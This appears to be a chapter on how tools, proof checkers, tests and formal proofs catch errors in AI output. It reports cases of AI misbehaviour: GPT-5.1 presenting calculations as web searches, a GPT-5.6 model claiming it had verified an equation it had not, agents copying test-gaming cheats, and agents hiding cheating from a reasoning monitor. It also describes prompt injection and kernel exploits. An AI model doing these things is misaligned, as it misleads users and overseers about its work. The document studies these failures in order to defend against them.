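The last of the four points includes telling the user truthfully what the tool did. OpenAI found a failure of this kind in GPT-5.1 Thinking and named it calculator hacking. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. A user could easily conclude that a web page supported the answer when the browser had only done a calculation. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behavior OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1.

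OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get reward in training without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model benefited because a sum, unlike a fact from a web page, needs no source. Most likely, training rewarded the model for using the browser without checking what it used it for, so a trivial sum got as much reward as a real search.

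Among later models, calculator hacking was more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a model grade samples of real ChatGPT conversations. The grader flagged calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The rate for a broader category, in which the model misstates a tool's output or invents a result, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, or about one response in 480. That is well below the 1% assumed for each point in the pay example, but the count includes conversations that needed no tool, so the rate among answers that relied on one must be higher.

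OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.6 Sol traffic. To simulate traffic, OpenAI takes past conversations and has the new model write the next response. The same method had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service, and OpenAI has since improved the simulation. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is encouraging, but real traffic would provide stronger evidence.

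Related behavior still occurs. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. The script had been given the expected value instead of producing it through the calculation the draft described.

### Hostile text in a tool's output

A search tool can work correctly and still return a page that someone wrote to mislead the model. The page might contain instructions to ignore the user and send private data elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI tests its models against known attacks of this kind in the output of search and function calls, on a scale where 1 is full resistance. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910. From the first of these models to the last, the gap to full resistance shrank by a factor of more than six.

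Model size mattered little within the newest family. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946, higher than the more expensive Sol, and the cheapest model, Luna, scored 0.897. These scores may overstate resistance to new attacks, since OpenAI warned that its similar tests for GPT-5.4 used examples from the same data as the model's training.

### What designers can do

The simplest way to prevent missed calls is to not let the model decide whether to call the tool. If a hospital's software sends every pay calculation to the calculator and offers no other tool, the first two factors in the product become 1. This works well when every question needs the tool. When only some do, there is reason to control calls more selectively, because forced search damaged good answers from GPT-OSS-120B.

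Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that prompts against needless tool calls also suppressed necessary ones. Their method instead uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the model needs the tool. It cut calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, whereas the best alternative with similar accuracy cut them by only 4.2%. With a similar classifier trained by Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of the subjects and scored as well as when it searched for all of them.

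When a system has many tools, designers can show the model only those that suit the task. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analyzing brain scans that does this. The system first picks the relevant tools from a list of short descriptions, then shows the model the full instructions for only those tools.

Software can check the arguments of each call before it runs. It can require every field, restrict a pay grade to grades that exist, and reject a salary outside the possible range. Requiring every field would have stopped the Spotify call, which lacked a song and a device. The range check may catch a monthly salary in the annual field, but it will accept last year's salary because that number is plausible. A safer design gives the model fewer values to fill in. The software can identify the nurse from her login and take her salary from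 the payroll database, so the model supplies only the percentage.

Designers can protect a tool's result by having software copy it into the answer. For example, the model writes a sentence with a blank for the new salary, and the software inserts the calculator's output. PAL (2022) similarly used the program's output as the answer. In Han and colleagues' system, the model writes a program that passes one tool's output straight to the next, so the model doesn't retype intermediate results. Copying prevents the model from replacing the correct figure with a mistyped or remembered one, but the sentence around the blank can still be wrong, for instance if it calls an annual salary monthly. Designers can remove that risk too for common questions by using fixed wording.

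If the hospital did all this for pay questions, only the arguments would still depend on the model. If the model got those right 99% of the time, the failure rate would fall from about 4% to 1%, a gain of 0.6 of a nine. The remaining failures would be requests the model misunderstood, such as a nurse's question about a 7.5% rise on top of one she has already had.

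## Proof checkers and whether the right statement was proved

A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but not that the proof establishes the statement the user had in mind. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, is a popular checker among mathematicians and AI developers.

### Statement, proof and kernel

The following definition comes from a talk by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and the small theorem below it uses the definition:

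```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem seven_is_odd : odd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if n equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. In the second line, "odd 7" is the statement and everything after ":=" is the proof term, an expression that contains the evidence. The proof term consists of the number 3, which is the value of k, and "rfl", which stands for the claim that the two sides of the equation compute to the same number. Lean computes 2 × 3 + 1, gets 7 and accepts the proof.

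If a model offers 4 instead of 3, the two sides come to 7 and 9, and Lean rejects the proof. If the model tries to prove that 8 is odd, no value of k works, so every attempt fails.

De Moura uses the same definition to state a more general theorem, that the square of an odd number is odd. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The proof therefore has to supply 2k² + 2k in place of the earlier 3. If a model drops a factor of 2 and supplies 2k² + k, a tired human reader could easily miss the mistake. Lean cannot match 4k² + 2k + 1 with 4k² + 4k + 1, so it stops at that step and reports an error.

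Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so authors mostly write short commands called tactics, each of which builds a piece of the term. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term. The kernel treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in other programming languages, and a proof is correct if its term has that type. Bugs in the tactics and careless mistakes by the author are tolerable because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

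Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the proof term, not on the size or skill of the model that wrote it. If the kernel is sound, the only downside of retrying is the computing time it takes.

A model's skill affects how often it finds a proof. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Showing the model Lean's error messages from its previous attempt helped more than any other feature they added. Independent attempts without those messages barely helped on the harder problems. The paper also describes an earlier case in which feedback from Lean let specialized models set a record on the same benchmark, beating models 20 times their size.

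### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it is trusting the kernel, the axioms the proof starts from, and the definitions and statement that give the theorem its meaning.

Axioms are the easiest to inspect. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones, and mathematicians accept all three. An author can add more, or write "sorry", which makes Lean treat a missing proof as if it existed. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any that "sorry" introduced.

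An extra assumption can be legitimate if the author declares it. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) gives a proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI assistants wrote the Lean version. The proof takes one inequality of Ramanujan as given. Lean has verified that the theorem follows from the inequality, but accepting the theorem itself requires trusting the inequality too.

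Definitions are harder to inspect, because no command can list the misleading ones. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote seven tiny files that all build without an error message. One is honest and proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Most of the others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5:

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | A person reading the statement and its definitions |
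| Added axiom or missing proof | 2 | The list of axioms |
| Proof that bypasses the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the finished file |

A file could, for instance, redefine the symbol 5 to mean 4. The proof would then be valid, and every kernel would correctly accept it.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

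*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. When one data type contains another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle the combination. Any parameter that the inner type never used was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel did not check it, and an ill-formed expression in that position could lead to the contradiction. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix one hour after they received the report.

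The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof again with a second kernel written by someone else. As with AI judges, a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have this bug, but a version from the week before had an unrelated one, and the false disproof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

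Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against the whole approach. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura's account, two days later, gives several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one it found. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, and nobody had relied on a false theorem because of them. They are good evidence that the two programs fail in different places, though they don't show how often a second checker catches an error the kernel missed in ordinary use.

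De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and one command that runs them all. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

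Even then, some software has to be trusted. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and on the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled program uses. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the runtime, not the kernel. Lean mishandled requests for a slice of text at an extremely large position, and Ilunga used this to display a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue check marks beside it. To guard against faults in the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's.

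These bugs matter more now that models write so many proofs, since a model under pressure to succeed might look for a bug instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit Lean this way unless someone asked it to. Exploiting the known bugs required elaborate, purpose-built code. A false proof now also has to exploit a flaw in every kernel that checks it, although the flaws can be unrelated, as they were in the Collatz case. If a proof passes several up-to-date kernels, a kernel error is a much smaller worry than a mismatch between the formal statement and the question.

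### Checked and unchecked proofs in 2026

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues write that language models reason well about mathematics but are too unreliable for research. To address this, they had models write proofs in Lean and ran the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems.

In one early case, in January 2026, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for another of Erdős's problems. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), this was the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system had solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The proof existed only as Lean code at first, so mathematicians knew it was valid before they had a version they could comfortably read. The paper translates it into ordinary mathematical prose.

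By the autumn, AI systems were producing such proofs in bulk. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

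*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about using Lean in mathematics, reports that none of the three manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because the three share one error and 55% of the release had no Lean code, so a single error landing at random would probably have fallen among the unchecked papers. The way the kernel works is better evidence. A wrong sign in a Lean proof produces a step that does not follow, as in the example of the odd square, and the kernel rejects it. Errors of this class therefore fall to practically zero in the formal proofs that Lean has accepted. The paper's written argument can still contain a wrong sign, because Lean does not check the prose, but the theorem as stated in Lean still holds.

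Fewer main theorems have this protection than the 45% suggests. Xena Project counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved every main theorem. It published the code to accompany the papers, and some of it was probably unfinished. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title could wrongly conclude that its main theorem had been checked.

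Some of the year's most important results have complete Lean proofs. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, it was already in Lean, and others rechecked it with con-leche. People could therefore accept the proof without reading the argument, as long as they had read the statement.

Rechecking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The Xena Project post reports that its author's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, and that he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Longer proofs take more computation to check, but the size of the model that wrote the proof makes no difference.

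### A missing condition

Formalization is the translation of an informal statement into a language that a checker can read. A small omission at this stage can change a theorem completely. Lean's website gives this definition of a prime number and a theorem about primes:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor :
    ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n
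```

A number n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and n divides it. The theorem is that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. To prove it, one shows that such a number is either prime or has a smaller divisor greater than 1, then repeats the argument for that divisor.

Suppose a model leaves out the condition "1 < n" in the definition of a prime. No number lies strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 passes the remaining test and counts as prime. Since 1 divides every number, it is a "prime factor" of every number. The theorem now has a one-line proof that works for every n, and it contains no information about real primes. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid. The theorem's name and wording have not changed, so a reader who doesn't check the definition will see nothing wrong.

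A missing condition can also make the formal version of a theorem false. In the Xena Project's example, someone quickly writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, forgetting to require that a, b and c be positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

This second kind of mistake is less dangerous, because no one can prove a false statement, and repeated failure prompts someone to recheck the statement. It becomes dangerous if the user asks the model to either prove or refute the statement. The model could then "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem by setting all three variables to zero, and Lean would confirm the refutation.

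People therefore tend to notice mistranslations that make a statement too strong, but not those that make it too weak. This limits how far a successful proof can confirm that the statement is right. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic objects. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for 26 exceptional groups, and Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition had replaced one of the exceptional groups with something else, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But if a mistake had added a spurious entry to the list, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

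### How often automatic formalization is faithful

A person who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with the original in minutes. But models now write more formal mathematics than people can read, and they also write the definitions.

*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) studies how a translation goes wrong when a proof gets stuck. The system translates a published algorithm, a theorem about it and the proof into Lean. The algorithms come from stochastic optimization, which finds good solutions from noisy measurements and is used to train neural networks.

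One example involves a method called stochastic mirror descent. The published theorem assumes that the noise averages out to zero at any point fixed in advance. Its proof uses this assumption at a point the algorithm has reached, which depends on earlier noise. The step is legitimate, but Lean requires a separate argument for it. A model that cannot find that argument can easily add the missing fact to the theorem's assumptions instead. Lean then accepts the proof, but the theorem now assumes part of what the paper had proved.

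ProofLoom tries to prevent this with a second AI agent, the Judge, which compares each proposed change to the formal version with the published text. It rejects changes that add an unsupported assumption or weaken the conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested its effect on 43 recorded points at which a proof had become stuck:

| System | Faithful repairs | Incorrect repairs | Incorrect share of these repairs |
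|---|---|---|---|
| With the Judge | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Without the Judge | 29 | 6 | 17% |

The difference is only five cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction is plausible, though, because the Judge reviews each change to the formal model before the system accepts it. Other parts of the system also compare the Lean version with the published text, but mainly by tracing the steps of the proof or inspecting the finished work. Lean cannot make these comparisons, because an unfaithful change can still compile. The Judge is a language model, so the final error rate depends on its reading of the text, which the kernel's guarantee does not cover.

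People who rated the finished formalizations on a seven-point scale gave ProofLoom an average of 6.3 on textbook algorithms and 6.4 on algorithms from research papers. The best of six competing systems got 4.9 and 5.0. Across 33 algorithms, ProofLoom also found 28 mistakes in the published sources, which were wrong formulas, gaps in proofs or mismatches between an algorithm and its analysis. In one case it found a counterexample to a textbook corollary. A mismatch between a paper and its Lean version can therefore come from a mistake in the paper rather than in the translation.

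Small collections can also contain valid proofs that are described inaccurately. After Xena Project's post appeared, the owners of a small website examined the 26 Lean files behind their pages. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Another kernel would not have found any of these errors, because kernels do not check how a website describes a proof.

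Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They separate two tasks that people often confuse. In the easier one, someone has already translated the statement faithfully, and the AI can prove it in any valid way. In the harder one, the AI must translate a whole text, including its definitions and written argument, without changing the meaning. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case.

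Their main example is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since a different valid proof of the right statement is just as good. But it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument, which Lean has not checked. The theoretical result rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but it does not estimate how often a model mistranslates the texts that mathematicians actually write.

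Designers can reduce how much people have to read. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that keeps the statements to be proved in a separate file from the proofs. The system proved all seven target theorems from two research papers, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A reviewer has to read only the seven statements and the definitions behind them, because the kernel checks the rest. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works similarly. People review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and software then checks the submitted proofs.

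Definitions need the most care, because many theorems can depend on the same one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. If a library contained a faulty definition of a prime number, every later theorem about primes would inherit the fault and still compile.

### Written policies as logic

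Companies have begun to apply the same idea to their own rules. Suppose the hospital's pay policy reads: "Nurses with more than a year's service receive a 7.5% rise unless they are on probation." A model can translate the sentence into a logical rule:

(service > 12 months) and (not on probation) → rise = 7.5%

A nurse writes that she has worked at the hospital for two years and asks about her pay. A chatbot tells her she will get 7.5%. A model translates her question and the chatbot's answer into the same terms. A program called a solver then looks for a situation that fits the rule and the nurse's facts but contradicts the answer. It finds one, in which she is on probation, so the answer does not follow from what she said. If she adds that she is not on probation, no such situation exists, and the solver confirms the answer.

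The solver has the same role as the kernel. Its logic is exact, and it doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Any remaining errors come mostly from the two translations. The hospital translates the policy once, so a manager can read the rules and correct them. If the translation had left out the exception for probation, the solver would wrongly confirm a rise for every nurse on probation until someone noticed. The system translates each new question and answer, and no one reads those translations before the nurse gets her reply.

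Some sentences also have no single correct translation. The policy does not specify whether a year at another hospital counts as service, but a formal rule must either count it or exclude it. Writing the rule at least forces the hospital to notice the gap.

Amazon sells a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, through its cloud service and advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is the company's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case rather than an average. It measures how often the check is right about an answer, not how often the chatbot's answers are right.

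A single accuracy figure also leaves out the error rate among the answers that pass, which matters most to the nurse. Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the check misjudges 1% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, its accuracy is 99%, and about 0.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a gain of almost two nines. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, its accuracy is also 99%, but 1.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a gain of only about one nine.

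*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Amazon researchers, reports that their system achieved more than 99% soundness on their own benchmarks, so it very rarely certified a statement that did not follow from the policy. It did this partly by translating each statement several times and comparing the results. Repetition removes random slips but not a misreading of "service" that every translation shares. A system can also achieve high soundness by declining to certify many correct answers, which the hospital would then have to send to a person.

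To learn its own error rate, a hospital would have to test the product on its own policy. The most useful test questions would be about nurses on probation, nurses with exactly one year's service and nurses who had moved from another hospital, because a plausible translation is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

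## Software: format rules, types, tests and proofs

Suppose the hospital now asks a model to write its payroll software. One mistake could affect every nurse's pay, but outside programs can examine code far more thoroughly than they can examine prose. The table lists four kinds of check, roughly ordered by how much each can establish about what a program does.

| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
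|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Output that another program cannot read | Wrong values in the right format |
| Types and memory safety | Values of the wrong kind, access to the wrong memory | Wrong formulas |
| Tests | Faults that the chosen inputs trigger | Faults on other inputs |
| Proofs | Every violation of the stated property | Anything the property leaves out |

Tests come after types because they can show that a formula is wrong, which a type system usually cannot. They guarantee nothing about untested inputs.

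### Format rules

Programs exchange data in strict formats such as JSON, which gives each value a name. After reading a nurse's question, a model might have to send the payroll software this record:

```
{"grade": "Band 6", "annual_salary": 41250, "rise_percent": 7.5}
```

If the model writes "about 41,250" instead of the number, the payroll software cannot read the record. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid record under a grammar, the formal rules of the format. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's own probability for a token t in A, the new probability is

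p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A)

Suppose when the model reaches the salary, it gives a probability of 40% to "about", 36% to the start of the right figure, and 24% to the start of the monthly figure, 3437. The grammar allows only a number here, so "about" falls to zero and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. This eliminates malformed records but makes records with the monthly salary more common, and the payroll software accepts those. Discarding malformed records and asking the model again would give the same split, but more slowly.

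When OpenAI introduced this feature in 2024, it tested a version of GPT-4o on complicated JSON formats. The model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. This is about the clearest case of a tool removing an entire class of errors at any model size.

The guarantee doesn't cover a record cut off by the model's length limit. A grammar can also cause errors. If it requires a salary and the nurse never gave one, the model has to make up a number, so a careful developer also allows "null" for missing data. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models of that period reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. A developer can let the model reason in ordinary text first and constrain only the final record.

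### Types and memory safety

A type specifies what kind of value something is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In many programming languages, a type checker examines the code before it runs and rejects operations that mix types incorrectly. It checks every line, including those that rarely run.

Programmers can define their own types to catch more mistakes. This example, in the language Rust, separates annual from monthly salaries:

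```
struct Annual(f64);
struct Monthly(f64);

fn after_rise(salary: Annual, percent: f64) -> Annual {
    Annual(salary.0 * (1.0 + percent / 100.0))
}
```

Both types hold an ordinary decimal number, which Rust calls f64. If the model writes code that passes a monthly salary to this function, the program will not compile. But this protection begins only once a number is labeled. If the code reads a monthly figure from a file and labels it "Annual", the type checker will not detect the mistake. It would also miss an error in the formula, such as dividing the percentage by 10 instead of 100.

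In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler and colleagues constrained decoding by blocking tokens that could not lead to a correctly typed program in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. This cut the number of programs that failed to compile by more than half. Blocking only syntax errors would have removed fewer than a tenth of the failures, because the models rarely made them.

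Memory safety prevents a more dangerous class of error. In C and C++, a program can try to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list and get whatever lies next in memory, perhaps another nurse's bank details. Attackers exploit such mistakes to steal data or take control of a computer. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. The compiled program also checks list positions as it runs, so trying to read the eleventh item stops the program instead of exposing the data.

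*Five Nine Problems*, an engineer's essay on software that must almost never fail, argues from the long history of C and C++ that programmers cannot avoid all memory errors by care alone. Supporting this, Google reported in 2025 that Android had one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. One case is too few for an exact ratio, but the rate of these vulnerabilities is more than 99.9% lower in Rust.

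Brooker (2026), in *It's time to be right*, counts languages like Rust among the tools that let AI agents avoid entire classes of serious defects. Rust guarantees memory safety except in blocks of code marked "unsafe", where programmers take responsibility for memory themselves. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in a program's logic, so a memory-safe payroll program can still calculate the wrong pay.

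### What a passing test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Five Nine Problems* describes a fault that testing missed. Its author wrote code that failed whenever a checksum, a short number computed from the input, was zero, which happened for one input in 65,536. Code review and a limited number of random tests didn't catch the fault, and the program failed within an hour of going into service.

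If a program fails on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − q)^n

Ten thousand random tests would have missed the checksum fault 86% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 196,000 tests. If the fault were ten times rarer, affecting one input in 655,360, the same chance would take ten times as many tests. Demonstrating each further nine of reliability by random testing therefore requires ten times as many tests.

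Good testers find more errors by choosing inputs where mistakes are likely, such as a salary of zero or a hire date of February 29. A low average failure rate still gives little protection against an attacker, who searches for an input that fails.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Researchers have repeatedly found that popular programming benchmarks accept wrong answers. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, which uses about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval's 164 short problems. GPT-4's score fell from 88% to about 76%, so roughly one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

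Weak tests also let wrong answers pass in SWE-bench, where a model fixes real bugs in open-source projects and the projects' own tests check the fix. *UTBoost* (2025), by Yu and colleagues, used a language model to write additional tests and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. The corrections affected about a quarter of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had already screened for quality.

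Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed and reported in 2026 that at least 59% of those problems had this flaw. Some tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned.

Passing a project's tests doesn't mean a patch is good enough for its maintainers to merge. The research organization METR asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would reject about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Not all of these were wrong, because maintainers also reject code that is hard to read or doesn't fit the project. Newer agents may do better, but the tests would still not measure readability.

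### Gamed tests

A check loses value when developers reward a model for passing it. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 programming problems. It never finds a right answer to the other 20, but one attempt in a hundred passes by exploiting a gap in the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. If the model attempts each problem once, an average of 80.2 programs pass, and only about 0.25% of those are wrong.

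If the developer then trains the model further and rewards every pass, the exploit is the only behavior that earns a reward on the 20 hard problems, so training can make it routine. In that case, all 100 programs eventually pass, but 20 of them are wrong. The tests haven't changed, but their false acceptance rate was measured on the original model and no longer applies.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that a model may not need further training to behave this way. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete. In some experiments, the agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, often labeled with whether it had passed the automatic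 check.

These are results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

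The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied the approach, probably in part because the record contained a working method as well as a verdict. The verdict also affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

These rates are probably higher than they would be with sound tests, because honest work could not pass the faulty ones. They also vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

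The experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they do not measure how rewards affect a model during training. Baker and colleagues measured this in a 2025 study that Vaid describes. They added a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. A model cannot tailor its program to inputs it has never seen, but it may still learn what the tests miss if their results are used as a training reward. A proof has no such gaps for the property it covers, because it applies to every input.

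### Proofs about whole programs

Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test can show that a program fails on at least one input, while a proof shows that the program behaves as stated on every input.

Until recently, such proofs took so much work that only a few critical programs had them. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof shows functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

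In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced proofs for far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data into a library to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continually on open-source software.

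A fuzz test already contains a simple specification, since the library should not crash whatever data it receives. The researchers turned that expectation into a formal statement about every possible input. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, examined it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

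| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Starting points | 239 fuzz tests from the 123 libraries |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB |
| Program | A single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with all its code in one file |
| Environment | A formal model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory |

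An assertion is a condition in the code, and the program stops if the condition is false. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

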